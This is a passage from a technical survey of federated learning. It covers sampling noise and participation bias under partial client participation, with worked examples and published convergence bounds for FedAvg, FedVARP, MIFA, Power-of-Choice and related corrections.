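Clients store nothing between rounds, which suits phones, but the method requires two full training runs and so doubles communication and computation. Subtracting one run's model from the other's also amplifies random fluctuations. If the runs are independent and their variance is proportional to η, the combination has six times the variance of the first run, so the server should average the models over many rounds before it combines them. Mangold and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks to order η²K² + η^{3/2}K, but leave open how fast the averaged estimate converges to that level.

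One experiment compared extrapolation with SCAFFOLD on logistic regression with ten clients, using two synthetic datasets. The first had very noisy but identically distributed data, and the second had little noise but data that differed greatly between clients. Extrapolation reduced the bias on the noisy data, but SCAFFOLD did not. On the heterogeneous data, SCAFFOLD removed the bias, while extrapolation removed only part of it.

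## Sampling noise from hearing only some clients

Client drift occurs even when every client takes part in every round. If the server receives updates from only S of the n clients, a second error appears, because the average update depends on which clients the server draws. If it draws them uniformly at random and all clients have equal weight, each client has probability S/n of being sampled, so the sampled average equals the average over all n clients in expectation. In any single round, the two differ by a random amount, called the sampling noise. Larger batches do not reduce this noise, since a client that computes its gradient exactly can still be unrepresentative of the others.

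### The variance of a sampled average

Let $u_i$ be the direction that client i would report if the server drew it, $\bar u$ the average over all n clients, and $b_i=u_i-\bar u$ client i's deviation from that average. The error of the sampled average is the sum of the drawn clients' deviations, divided by S. The server draws a given client with probability S/n and a given pair with probability S(S − 1)/(n(n − 1)), so the expected squared error is

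$$\frac1{S^2}\left[\frac Sn\sum_{i}\|b_i\|^2+\frac{S(S-1)}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle b_i,b_j\rangle\right].$$

The deviations sum to zero. The square of their sum is therefore also zero, which means that the sum over pairs equals minus the sum of squares. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac1S\sum_{i\in\mathcal S_t}u_i-\bar u\Big\|^2=\frac1S\cdot\frac{n-S}{n-1}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\|b_i\|^2 .$$

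With K = 1 and exact gradients, the last factor is at most ζ², so the variance is at most (ζ²/S)·(n − S)/(n − 1). For longer local training, Wang, Huang and colleagues imagine that all n clients train in every round and the server draws its sample afterwards. This does not change the outcome, because the draw does not depend on the training, and it lets them apply the same formula to sums of K gradients.

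If the server draws with replacement, it may pick the same client twice. The draws are then independent, so the pair terms average to zero and the variance is ζ²/S. For n = 100, the two schemes compare as follows.

| S | Variance without replacement | Variance with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ζ² | ζ² |
| 10 | 0.091 ζ² | 0.1 ζ² |
| 50 | 0.010 ζ² | 0.02 ζ² |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 ζ² |

A hundred draws with replacement from a hundred clients reach only about 63 different clients on average, so some noise remains. When n is much larger than S, sampling with and without replacement give nearly the same noise. As in an opinion poll, that noise depends on the number of sampled clients, not on their share of the population. Sampling a thousand phones out of a million gives a variance of about 0.001 ζ², far less than sampling ten clients out of a hundred.

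Sampling noise persists at the optimum. In the drift section's example, the clients have the losses ½x² and 2(x − 10)², and their gradients at the optimum x = 8 are 8 and −8. If the server draws one of the two per round, with K = 1, η = 0.1 and $\eta_s=1$, a model at 8 moves to 7.2 or 8.8. In the long run it fluctuates around 8 with a standard deviation of 1.24, which falls to 0.36 with η = 0.01.

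### The first rate for sampled, non-IID clients

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved what they believed to be the first convergence rate for FedAvg that assumes neither IID data nor full participation. For strongly convex losses, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of SGD steps, KT in this notation, if the step size falls at the same rate. Their count of rounds needed for an error ε is roughly proportional to

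$$\frac1\varepsilon\left[\Big(1+\frac1S\Big)KM^2+\frac{A}{K}+M^2\right],$$

where A collects gradient noise, heterogeneity and the starting error. M² bounds the expected squared length of every stochastic gradient, which is a stronger assumption than a bound on ζ². As K grows, the count first falls and then rises, so there is a best number of local steps.

According to this bound, S hardly matters, since going from one client per round to all of them could at most halve the first term. Li and colleagues concluded that a server can sample few clients without slowing convergence much, and S had little influence in their experiments with logistic regression. But on the two-digit MNIST split, McMahan and colleagues had needed more than four times as many rounds with one client as with ten. The bound understates the effect of S because it overstates the error from drift. In the factor 1 + 1/S,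 the 1 comes from drift and the 1/S from sampling. The proof bounds the drift error at order η² per step, the same as the sampling error, whereas later proofs reduce the drift error to order η³. Li and colleagues' experiments also used a step size that fell as 1/(1 + t), which suppresses sampling noise quickly.

The same paper shows that the step size η has to decrease, because with a constant η and K ≥ 2, FedAvg can end at a distance of order η(K − 1) from the optimum even when gradients are exact. This is the drift bias described in the previous section. Client sampling is a separate reason to decrease η, even at K = 1, because it keeps the model fluctuating when the step size is constant.

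Li and colleagues also compared two ways to keep the average correct in expectation when clients have unequal weights $p_i$. In the first, the server draws clients with replacement, client i with probability $p_i$, and takes a plain average of their models. In the second, it draws clients uniformly without replacement and multiplies each returned model by $np_i/S$. These multipliers sum to 1 only on average, so they can inflate or shrink the whole model in any one round. On an MNIST split with very unequal clients, the first scheme converged best and the second was unstable. Moving the weights from the averaging into the clients' losses stabilised the second scheme but slowed it.

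### Why sampling usually outweighs drift

Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FedVARP*, separate the errors of FedAvg for smooth non-convex losses. Write $h=\eta_s\eta K$ for the total step of a round, as before, and F for the initial loss minus the lowest possible one. For small enough steps, and up to constant factors, the smallest expected squared gradient over T rounds is at most

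$$\frac{F}{hT}+\underbrace{\frac{hL\sigma^2}{SK}+\eta^2L^2(K-1)\sigma^2}_{\text{gradient noise}}+\underbrace{hL\,\frac{\zeta^2}{S}\,\frac{n-S}{n-1}}_{\text{client sampling}}+\underbrace{\eta^2L^2K(K-1)\zeta^2}_{\text{client drift}} .$$

Here ζ² must bound the squared distance of every client's gradient from the global gradient, not just the average of that squared distance over clients. The sampling term is the variance formula above multiplied by hL. It is zero when S = n, and the drift term is zero when K = 1.

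The sampling term is proportional to the step size and the drift term to its square. Suppose n is very large, $\eta_s=1$ and ηKL = 0.02. With S = 10, sampling contributes 0.002 ζ² and drift at most 0.0004 ζ². Halving η halves the sampling term and quarters the drift bound. Long runs need small steps, so sampling eventually dominates, and Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call it the main source of error in FedAvg. However, which term is larger at a given step size depends on S. In the same example, the sampling term equals the drift bound at S = 50, and at S = 1,000 the drift bound is twenty times the sampling term. Drift may be far below its bound, since it vanishes for quadratic losses with equal curvature, while the sampling variance follows from an exact identity.

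### Whether local steps amplify the noise

Published rates seem to disagree about the role of K. Yang, Fang and Liu (2021), in *Achieving Linear Speedup with Partial Worker Participation in Non-IID Federated Learning*, bound the squared gradient by a term of order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\sqrt{ST}}+\frac1T$$

when the server samples clients, and Jhunjhunwala and colleagues derive the same growth with √K. By this bound, 100 local steps make the leading error ten times as large as one step does, and the server needs 100 times as many rounds to make up for it. Yet the FedAvg rate that Karimireddy and colleagues published in 2020 has no such factor. Sampling adds a number of rounds proportional to

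$$\Big(1-\frac Sn\Big)\frac{G^2F}{S\,\varepsilon^2},$$

so the corresponding error falls as $1/\sqrt{ST}$ whatever K is. (The comparison table of Yang and colleagues lists this rate with an extra factor S, which would cancel the benefit of sampling more clients. The 2020 conference paper does not have that factor.) The sampling term of Wang, Huang and colleagues in 2026 is also free of K.

The difference comes from the step sizes. In the bound with separate errors, K affects the sampling term only through h. Yang and colleagues and Jhunjhunwala and colleagues both set $\eta=1/(\sqrt T KL)$ and $\eta_s=\sqrt{KS}$, so the total step is

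$$h=\frac1L\sqrt{\frac{KS}{T}}$$

and grows with √K. This is a good choice against gradient noise, because a direction averaged over K batches is less noisy and the server can afford a larger step. But all K batches come from the same client, and averaging them does not make that client any more representative. The larger step therefore magnifies the sampling noise. If the server step size is √S instead, h no longer depends on K, and the theorem of Yang and colleagues itself gives a sampling term of order $\zeta^2/\sqrt{ST}$.

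The two-client example shows both behaviours. The server again draws one client per round, with $\eta_s=1$.

| η | K | ηK | Centre of fluctuation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 6.04 | 4.06 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 7.78 | 1.22 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 7.76 | 1.22 |

Ten local steps more than triple the fluctuation if η stays at 0.1, but neither ten nor a hundred increase it if ηK stays at 0.1. The standard deviation from sampling also exceeds the drift bias in every row. At η = 0.1 and K = 10, the standard deviation is 4.06 and the bias is 1.96.

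Holding h fixed also stops the term F/(hT) from improving with K. With sampled and heterogeneous clients, local steps reduce only the gradient noise. If S is much smaller than n, the noise term σ²/(SK) falls below the sampling term ζ²/S once K exceeds σ²/ζ², and further local steps then do little to reduce the leading-order error. Wang, Huang and colleagues derive a similar threshold in their own constants. With full participation there is no sampling term, so h can grow with √K, and Yang and colleagues obtain a leading error of order $1/\sqrt{nKT}$.

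The experiments leave largely unsettled how sampling noise depends on K. Yang and colleagues found that more local training helped a small network on non-IID MNIST with 10 of 100 clients per round, although their bound for sampled clients rises with K. However, they used η = 0.1 and $\eta_s=1$ rather than the step sizes in the bound. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the dependence on K directly with 40 one-parameter clients, comparing S = 4 with S = 40 for K between 3 and 200. The part of the error that they attribute to sampling did not grow with √K. But they set η = 0.01/K, which keeps ηK fixed, and the general bound of Yang and colleagues also predicts no growth in that case, so the test cannot distinguish the two analyses.

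### A bound with weaker assumptions

The 2026 analysis improves on the earlier ones mainly by not needing the constants ζ and ψ, which do not exist for some smooth losses. Wang, Huang and colleagues give a counterexample with two clients, whose losses are $r+\tfrac12r\sin\sqrt r$ and $r-\tfrac12r\sin\sqrt r$, where $r(x)=\sqrt{1+x^2}$. The oscillations cancel in the average loss, r, whose slope stays between −1 and 1, but each client's slope swings more and more widely as x grows.

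They replace the missing constants with a property of every smooth loss that has a lower bound: its squared gradient is at most 2L times the distance of the loss from its lowest value. Averaging this over the clients gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\le2L\big[f(x)-f_{\min}+\Gamma\big],$$

where $f_{\min}$ is the lowest value of the shared loss and Γ is the gap, introduced in the first section, between that value and the average of the clients' own lowest losses. In the counterexample Γ is at most ½. As the model improves, f(x) approaches $f_{\min}$ and the bound on the sampling noise tightens.

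The assumptions also allow the gradient noise to grow with the loss. Client i's variance can be as large as $C[f_i(x)-f_{i,\min}]+D$, for constants C and D, instead of being bounded by a fixed σ². This suits regression, for example, where a model that fits the data poorly makes large errors and its gradients vary widely between batches.

The third addition by Wang, Huang and colleagues is a proof that the gradient tends to zero along the whole run with probability one. Bounds like the one in *FedVARP* limit only the expected gradient at the best of T rounds, and the server cannot identify that round. The proof requires step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as a small constant divided by t + 1. It gives no convergence rate, and for a non-convex loss a vanishing gradient does not guarantee a minimum.

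In one experiment, they compared the two measures of heterogeneity by moving the optima of 40 clients further apart while keeping every client's slope between −1 and 1. The smallest possible ζ² + ψ² stayed between 0.956 and 0.998, but Γ rose from 4.8 to 52.7, and with S = 4 the final excess loss rose about fivefold. This supports Γ as a measure of difficulty, but only weakly as a measure of sampling noise, because the excess loss rose elevenfold even with all 40 clients participating.

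### Similar curvature does not reduce it

Sampling noise remains even when the clients' losses are quadratic with equal curvature, the case in which drift bias disappears. In the drift section's equal-curvature example, the two clients have optima at 0 and 10. When both participate in every round, their errors cancel and FedAvg settles at exactly 5. If the server draws only one client per round, the errors don't cancel within a round, and with η = 0.1 and K = 10 the shared model fluctuates around 5 with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

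Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Theoretical Perspective on Data Heterogeneity in Federated Optimization*, prove this more generally. They define a constant $L_h$ that limits how far the average of the clients' gradients, each taken at that client's own local model, can be from the shared gradient at the average model. For quadratic losses, $L_h$ is the largest deviation of a client's Hessian from the mean Hessian, so equal curvature gives $L_h=0$. In their bound, the effect of heterogeneity through drift is $\eta^2L_h^2(K-1)^2\zeta^2$, but the sampling term is

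$$\frac{hL_g\zeta^2}{S},$$

where $L_g$ is the smoothness constant of the shared loss. $L_h$ describes what cancels when the server averages all n clients, and a sample of them is only a random estimate of that average. (They sample with replacement, so their term lacks the factor that vanishes at S = n.)

For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with each client's images all from one class, they estimated $L_h$ at about 2 and $L_g$ at about 323. This gap would explain why many local steps often work well in practice even when ζ² is large. With 10 of 100 clients per round and half or three quarters of each client's data from a single class, the largest K they tried, 80, reached the lowest training loss for a given number of rounds. They also obtained a sampling term without √K by tuning the step size to σ² + Kζ², two years before the analysis of Wang, Huang and colleagues.

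### Reusing the updates of absent clients

The server can also estimate what the absent clients would have sent. In FedVARP, the algorithm of Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, the server keeps a vector $y_i$ for each client, initially zero, and local training is unchanged. Each round works as follows.

1. The server samples S clients, and each returns its update $\Delta_i$ after K local steps.
2. The server combines fresh and stored updates:
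$$v^t=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^ny_j+\frac1S\sum_{i\in\mathcal S_t}(\Delta_i-y_i).$$
3. It moves the shared model by $\eta_sv^t$.
4. For each sampled client, it replaces $y_i$ with $\Delta_i$.

The stored vectors cancel in expectation, so $v^t$ has the same mean as FedAvg's average. Its variance follows from the sampling formula with $\Delta_i-y_i$ in place of the update $\Delta_i$. The noise therefore depends directly on how much each client's update has changed since the server stored it, and no longer on how much clients differ from one another.

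In the example with η = 0.1 and K = 10, the two updates at x = 6.04 are −3.93 and +3.93. Once the server has stored both, $v^t$ is zero whichever client it draws. This removes the fluctuation of 4.06 but leaves the drift bias of 1.96. The general bound for FedVARP likewise has a drift term but no sampling term. SCAFFOLD's control variates address both errors but double the communication.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with S = 5 and 250 clients, most of which had images from only two classes, FedVARP took fewer than 536 rounds to reach 50% accuracy with a small convolutional network, while FedAvg took 1,158. The gains were smaller on the Shakespeare text, where the clients differed less.

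The memory needed is one vector of the model's size per client. For the MNIST network from the founding experiments, at four bytes per parameter, this is about 665 megabytes for 100 clients and 6.65 terabytes for a million phones. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues reduce it by storing one vector per cluster of similar clients, but this leaves sampling noise proportional to the differences within a cluster. On CIFAR-10, 55 clusters worked almost as well as 250 separate vectors. However, they grouped clients by the classes in each client's data, which a server would not normally know. For text, where each client was a role in a play, they grouped clients by play. A real server might group phones by region.

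*Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced MIFA a year earlier, with a simpler rule. The server averages the latest update from every client, whether fresh or old, with equal weights. The server can avoid the large memory use if each client stores its own last update and sends only the difference between that and its new one, because the server then needs to store only the running average. The same method would work for FedVARP, whose formula also contains only these differences.

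Equal weights bias MIFA's average towards past updates. MIFA also starts slowly if few clients report at first. With 5 of 250 clients in the first round, the other 245 entries in the average are zero, and the model moves a fiftieth as far as under FedAvg. The convergence proof therefore assumes that all clients take part in round one, which is unrealistic for phones. In experiments by Jhunjhunwala and colleagues that had no such round, FedVARP did better than MIFA throughout.

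In return, Gu and colleagues need no assumption about which clients are available when, as long as none stays away too long. Let a client's age be the number of rounds since it last took part, with mean $\bar a$ and maximum $a_{\max}$ over clients and rounds. For strongly convex losses, the error is of order

$$\frac{(\bar a+1)\,\sigma^2}{\mu nKT}$$

plus terms that fall as 1/T². They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence of this leading term on $\bar a$. Under uniform sampling, $\bar a+1$ is about n/S, so the term becomes σ²/(μSKT), the gradient noise of S clients, with no contribution from heterogeneity. One of the 1/T² terms, however, is multiplied by $a_{\max}^2$. With n = 100, S = 10, K = 10 and a longest absence of 50 rounds, the leading term takes over only after some 250,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

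These delays are too long when the clients are phones. *FedAdaVR* (2026), which combines stored updates with adaptive server steps, also removes heterogeneity from the leading term. Its bound shows the benefit of larger S and K once T exceeds about Kn²/S². With K = 10, that is 1,000 rounds for n = 100 and S = 10, but ten million for a million phones and S = 1,000. Models trained on phones typically train for at most 10,000 rounds. The step-size limit in FedVARP's theorem also tightens as n grows. It is close to FedAvg's for 100 clients and S = 10, but about ten times smaller for a million phones and S = 1,000.

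Old updates can also push the model in the wrong direction. In the example with client optima at 0 and 10, K = 1 and η = 0.1, suppose client 2 last trained when the model was at 0, so the server has stored its update of +4. The model has since reached the optimum at 8, where client 1 sends −0.8. MIFA averages the two updates and moves the model to 9.6. If client 2 remains absent, the server applies the same +4 in every round, and after ten rounds the model is at about 20.8, beyond both clients' optima. Under uniform sampling, the probability of missing client 2 for ten rounds in a row is about one in a thousand, but a client that is rarely available can easily be absent that long.

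Zhang, Figueiredo Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *FedSteer*, find that such staleness can destabilise training when some clients participate much less often than others. An earlier method, FedStale, multiplies stored updates by a factor below 1, which weakens them without correcting their direction. FedSteer instead keeps full updates only for a small core group of clients. When any other client reports, the server expresses its update as a weighted mix of the core clients' latest updates and stores just the weights. While that client is absent, the server applies the old weights to the core clients' newer updates, so the estimate of the absent client's update changes as training proceeds. With 100 clients and a core of ten, this cuts the memory for stored updates nearly tenfold. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy gains of over 7% in some settings and stable training in others where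 the compared methods collapsed. The estimate is accurate only if the core clients take part often enough and resemble the absent ones. The server must also know each client's probability of taking part, because the correction step divides by it.

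## Participation bias when some clients take part more often

Sampling noise averages out over many rounds if every client is equally likely to take part, but clients are seldom equally available. A phone that charges every night on home Wi-Fi takes part far more often than one that is rarely charging and on Wi-Fi at the same time. The shared model then settles at a point that favours the frequent participants. This shift is called participation bias, and neither more rounds nor smaller steps remove it.

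### Two clients with optima at 0 and 100

*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the bias with two equally weighted clients whose losses are ½x² and ½(x − 100)², so the shared optimum is x = 50. Suppose client 1 is available in 90% of rounds and client 2 in 10%, independently of each other, and the server averages the models of the clients that are present.

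| Present | Probability | Average optimum of those present |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 only | 0.81 | 0 |
| Both | 0.09 | 50 |
| Client 2 only | 0.01 | 100 |
| Neither | 0.09 | none, model unchanged |

Both losses have the same curvature, so K local steps take each client the same fraction $c=1-(1-\eta)^K$ of the way to its own optimum. The shared model moves that fraction of the way to the average in the last column. Its expected position in the long run is therefore the mean of that column over the rounds in which anyone is present:

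$$\frac{0.81\cdot0+0.09\cdot50+0.01\cdot100}{0.91}=\frac{5.5}{0.91}\approx6.04 .$$

The result does not depend on η or K. A smaller step reduces the fluctuation around 6.04 but does not move the centre. If both clients were available half the time, the centre would be 50.

Ying, Li and Yang (2025), in *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation*, describe a client's weight as the expected value of its share in the round's average, counting zero when it is absent. This weight is roughly proportional to availability only if all clients have similar availabilities. Client 2, for example, takes part a ninth as often as client 1 but gets less than a fifteenth of client 1's weight, because client 1 is also present in nine out of ten of the rounds that client 2 joins.

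Differences in local work can add to the bias. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) considers a server that samples clients uniformly and divides the sum of the updates it receives by a fixed S. If client i's upload succeeds with probability $r_i$ and the client takes $K_i$ local steps, then for small η its weight is proportional to $r_iK_i$. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and equal work, the model in the example would settle at 10. If client 2 also takes only five local steps while client 1 takes ten, the model settles at 5.3. A slow phone with a poor connection therefore loses influence both because its uploads fail more often and because it takes fewer steps.

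Xiang and colleagues also report an experiment with unsteady availability, which is harder to attribute to bias. They used FedAvg to train an image classifier on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 100 clients whose classes differed strongly. In round t every client was available with the same probability,

$$0.1\,[\gamma\sin(0.1\pi t)+1-\gamma].$$

Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 made availability swing more widely, and training and test accuracy both fell by over 10 points. But no client was more likely than another to take part in any given round, so participation did not favour any one client's optimum. The change also lowered mean availability from 0.09 to 0.05, or from nine clients per round to five on average, with none at the low point of each swing. Lower participation and more sampling noise could explain the loss of accuracy without any participation bias.

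### What FedAvg converges to under different patterns

Wang and Ji (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Federated Learning with Arbitrary Client Participation*, put the effect of any availability pattern into one term. Let $q_i^t$ be client i's weight in the average of round t, which is zero if the client is absent, with the weights of each round summing to 1. For windows of P rounds, they define δ²(P) as a bound on

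$$\Big\|\frac1P\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+P-1}\sum_{i=1}^nq_i^t\,\big(\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\big)\Big\|^2$$

for every x and every window. For smooth losses, the smallest expected squared gradient over the run is then at most of order δ²(P), plus terms that vanish with suitable step sizes as T grows. In the example, the two weights average 0.94 and 0.06 over long windows, so δ² approaches about 1,930. That is also the squared gradient of the shared loss at 6.04.

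The size of δ² depends on whether the weights even out over time, which gives the following classification.

| Availability | Where FedAvg ends up | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A point where the shared gradient is zero | Step size decreases |
| Fixed but unequal | An optimum of the loss weighted by participation | Independent rounds, small steps |
| Correlated across rounds | The correct solution only if long-run weights are equal | Past participation gradually stops mattering |
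| Cyclic | The correct solution, which the model circles if steps stay constant | Equal total weight for every client per cycle |
| Non-stationary | The correct solution if weights even out within each window, otherwise possibly no fixed point | Small steps relative to the window |

Wang and Ji call participation regularised if all clients have equal total weight in every window of P rounds, which makes δ²(P) zero. A server that can reach every client achieves this by cycling through them in a fixed order. If the weights are random but have equal means, δ²(P) shrinks as P grows. In both cases, Wang and Ji obtain a leading error of order $1/\sqrt{SKT}$, which matches the best rates for idealised random sampling.

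For random participation, however, this rate may apply only after too many rounds to be useful. When rounds are independent, the theorem requires at least $4v^4Kn^5$ rounds, where v² is the variance of a client's weight in a single round. If the server samples 10 of 100 clients uniformly and K = 10, the minimum is 324,000 rounds. The analysis is more useful for identifying which participation patterns cause bias than for predicting how long training takes.

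### Waiting periods make participation more equal

Many phone systems require a client to wait a minimum number of rounds before taking part again, mainly for privacy. Participation in one round therefore affects who can take part in the next. In *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) model this as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The state consists of the record of which clients took part during the waiting period. The server draws S clients from those that have waited long enough, with probabilities that depend on their fixed availabilities.

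With three clients of availabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, S = 1 and no waiting period, client 1 gets 80% of the turns. If every client must sit out one round after taking part, client 1 can never go twice in a row, and after either of the others has a turn, client 1 goes next with probability 0.8/0.9. Its long-run share π₁ therefore satisfies π₁ = (8/9)(1 − π₁), which gives about 47%. With a wait of two rounds, the clients take turns in a fixed order and each gets a third.

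For FedAvg with exact gradients, Sun and colleagues prove that the squared gradient falls to a floor of order

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\big|\pi_i-\tfrac1n\big|\Big)^2,$$

and that FedAvg cannot avoid such a floor without a correction. They also prove that longer waits bring the shares close to equality if the availabilities are not too far apart. In a calculation with 500 clients and random availabilities, the distance from equal shares shrank as the wait increased. However, a long wait leaves fewer clients to choose from, which can slow training when few phones are online.

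### Why taking turns can beat random sampling

Suppose the clients with optima at 0 and 100 are always available and the server uses one per round, either choosing at random with equal probability or alternating between them. Both schemes centre the model on 50. Under random sampling, its standard deviation is $50\sqrt{c/(2-c)}$, where c is again the fraction of the distance to its optimum that a client covers in a round. Under alternation, the model eventually ends each round exactly $50c/(2-c)$ above or below 50.

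| Fraction covered per round, c | Random: standard deviation | Alternating: distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (η = 0.1, K = 10) | 34.7 | 24.1 |
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

The squared error is proportional to c when clients are sampled randomly, but to c² when they alternate, because each client's update then almost cancels the previous one. A run of T rounds needs c of order (log T)/T to move away from its starting point. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error can therefore fall as 1/T with random sampling and as 1/T² with alternation.

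Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Federated Averaging with Cyclic Client Participation*, prove this speed-up for a wider class of losses. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the distance of the loss from its minimum. The n clients form J equal groups that become available in a fixed order, for instance by time zone, and the server samples S clients from the current group. With one exact gradient step per client, the only term that falls as slowly as 1/T is of order

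$$\frac{J\kappa\,\zeta_{\text{in}}^2}{\mu ST}\cdot\frac{n/J-S}{n/J-1},$$

where $\zeta_{\text{in}}$ bounds how far a client's gradient can be from its group's average and κ = L/μ. The second factor is the one from the sampling-variance formula, with a group in place of the whole population. The term disappears if the clients within a group have the same gradients or if the server uses the entire group. Differences between groups contribute only at order 1/T². Gradient noise brings back a 1/T term, although longer local training or larger batches reduce it.

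The bound from Cho and colleagues shows no advantage over ordinary sampling when the server cycles through groups of clients but selects only some clients from each group. But in experiments on images of clothing, with 100 clients and five per round, cyclic participation raised test accuracy by about 5 to 10% when the clients' data differed strongly and by 2 to 8% when they differed less. Intermediate numbers of groups also improved accuracy. They suggest that neural networks may not satisfy the condition in their theorem. With the largest number of groups, accuracy oscillated as the model adapted to each group in turn.

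The proof also requires the run to contain many cycles. If a million phones each take part once per cycle, with 1,000 per round, the theorem applies only after roughly 170,000 rounds, even if κ = 1. Phone models usually train for far fewer rounds. Grouping phones by time zone makes the cycles much shorter, but then the server samples only a small part of each group, and the faster rate depends on phones in the same group having similar data.

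Malinovsky, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Regularized Client Participation*, obtain a 1/T² convergence rate for strongly convex losses by shuffling at two levels. The server uses every client once per cycle, and each client goes through its own examples once, in shuffled order. The local shuffling also reduces the effect of gradient noise. Their method beat FedAvg in logistic regression with twelve clients, three per round. But they had shuffled the data before dividing it, so the clients hardly differed, and part of the gain may come from the local shuffling.

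### Choosing clients with high losses

A server can also favour some clients on purpose. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, propose Power-of-Choice, a method for selecting the clients in each round.

1. The server samples d candidates, where d is at least S, with probabilities equal to their shares of the data.
2. It sends them the current model, and each reports its loss.
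3. The S candidates with the highest losses do the training.

With d = S this is ordinary random sampling. A larger d favours the clients that the model serves worst, which tend to have large gradients and so produce faster progress. For strongly convex losses, Cho and colleagues measure the preference by a selection skew, the average excess loss of the selected clients divided by that of all clients. Excess loss means the loss above the client's own minimum. Their error bound contains a part that falls with training, faster if the skew is large, and a part that does not fall:

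$$\frac{8L\Gamma}{3\mu}\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{opt}}}{\rho_{\min}}-1\right).$$

Here $\rho_{\text{opt}}$ is the largest skew measured at the shared optimum, $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest skew anywhere, and Γ is the heterogeneity gap from the sampling section. Random selection has a skew of 1 everywhere, so the remaining error is zero.

In the drift section's example, the clients' losses are ½x² and 2(x − 10)². If the server always chooses the client with the higher loss and uses small steps, the model settles where the two losses are equal, at x = 6.67 instead of 8. The error arises because this selection rule minimises the largest loss, which is a different objective, though an engineer may want it for fairness.

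In tests with logistic regression on synthetic data, Power-of-Choice reached a given loss up to three times faster than random selection but ended with a slightly higher error. In a test that trained a neural network on images of clothing, with three of 100 clients taking part in each round, random selection needed 234 rounds to reach 60% accuracy, and choosing from six candidates needed 89. Final accuracy rose from 65% to 76% despite the lasting error in the bound. When the clients' data differed strongly, a small d worked better than a large one. A variant that saves computation by reusing losses from earlier rounds needed 98 rounds. Every variant has to rely on the losses that clients report, so a client that exaggerates its loss is more likely to be selected.

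### Corrections and the information they need

If the server knows each client's long-run share of turns $\pi_i$, it can multiply that client's update by $1/(n\pi_i)$. Suppose it uses one client per round, client 1 with probability 0.9 and client 2 with probability 0.1. The multipliers are 0.56 and 5, and the centre moves from 10 to the correct 50. But a rarely chosen client can now move the model a long way in one round. With η = 0.1 and K = 10, one round with client 2 takes the model from 50 to 213.

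Sun and colleagues estimate the shares instead. Each client divides the number of turns it has taken by the total number of turns so far, which it can work out from the round number. It then applies the multiplier to its local step size. This limits the jump but reintroduces drift when local training is long, because client 2 now covers nearly the whole distance to its optimum and client 1 covers less than half. With K = 10, the centre is only 20 for η = 0.1 but 49.5 for η = 0.001. Their proof accordingly uses small steps. In their MNIST experiments, the corrected method reached the loss that uniform sampling would have given, while FedAvg and FedVARP stayed visibly biased.

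Counting turns works poorly for phones that train a given model only once. A client whose first turn comes in round t gets the multiplier S(t + 1)/n, regardless of its true availability. With n = 1,000,000 phones and S = 1,000 per round, a phone's first update counts about three times as much in round 3,000 as in round 1,000.

Wang and Ji's correction applies when participation evens out over a known period of P rounds. The server adds up the changes to the model over those P rounds and multiplies the total by a factor above 1. In the alternating example with c = 0.01, multiplying by ten after every two rounds makes the model converge about as fast as with c = 0.1, but it settles at 50.25 at the end of each pair of rounds instead of 52.6. Wang and Ji tested this with 250 clients grouped by image class, with only two of the ten classes available at a time and a full cycle lasting 500 rounds.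 Amplifying every 500 rounds did better than both plain FedAvg and waiting to hear from every client before taking a step. Amplification cannot correct unequal shares of participation, because multiplying the total change does not alter where that change is zero.

MIFA does not require the availabilities to be known, because it gives every client's latest update equal weight. Ying and colleagues apply a similar idea to gradients in their algorithm FOCUS, where each client stores its last gradient and sends only the change. They prove that, with exact gradients and fixed, positive availabilities, the error shrinks geometrically without a decreasing step size, both for strongly convex losses and under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

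Xiang and colleagues designed FedSWE for availabilities that are unknown and change over time. It has three components.

- **Echoing:** a client multiplies its update by the number of rounds since it last took part, so one that returns after ten rounds counts tenfold.
- **Implicit gossiping:** the server sends out the new average at the end of a round, only to the clients that took part. Each of them starts its next turn from that model.
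- **Moving average:** the server includes k copies of its previous model in the average.

Echoing alone reduces the bias but does not remove it. In the example with availabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it raises the limit for small steps from 6 to about 37. Echoing fully compensates for client 2's absences, but client 1 is also present in most of the rounds client 2 joins, so client 2's update is usually averaged with client 1's. Gossiping removes the remaining bias. When clients average their models and each keeps the result, the sum of all the clients' models does not change. Only local training changes that sum, and echoing gives every client about the same total influence on it.

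The moving average is necessary when some groups of clients never take part in the same round. Suppose client 1 takes part only in even rounds and client 2 only in odd ones. Without the server's extra copies, each client continues from its own last model. Their models end at 0 and 100, and the server's model jumps between these values. The extra copies carry information from one round to the next. In the experiments, k ≈ n worked best, and larger values slowed training considerably.

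Xiang and colleagues compared the methods with 100 clients whose availability depended on their data and rose and fell over time. After 2,000 rounds the test accuracies were as follows.

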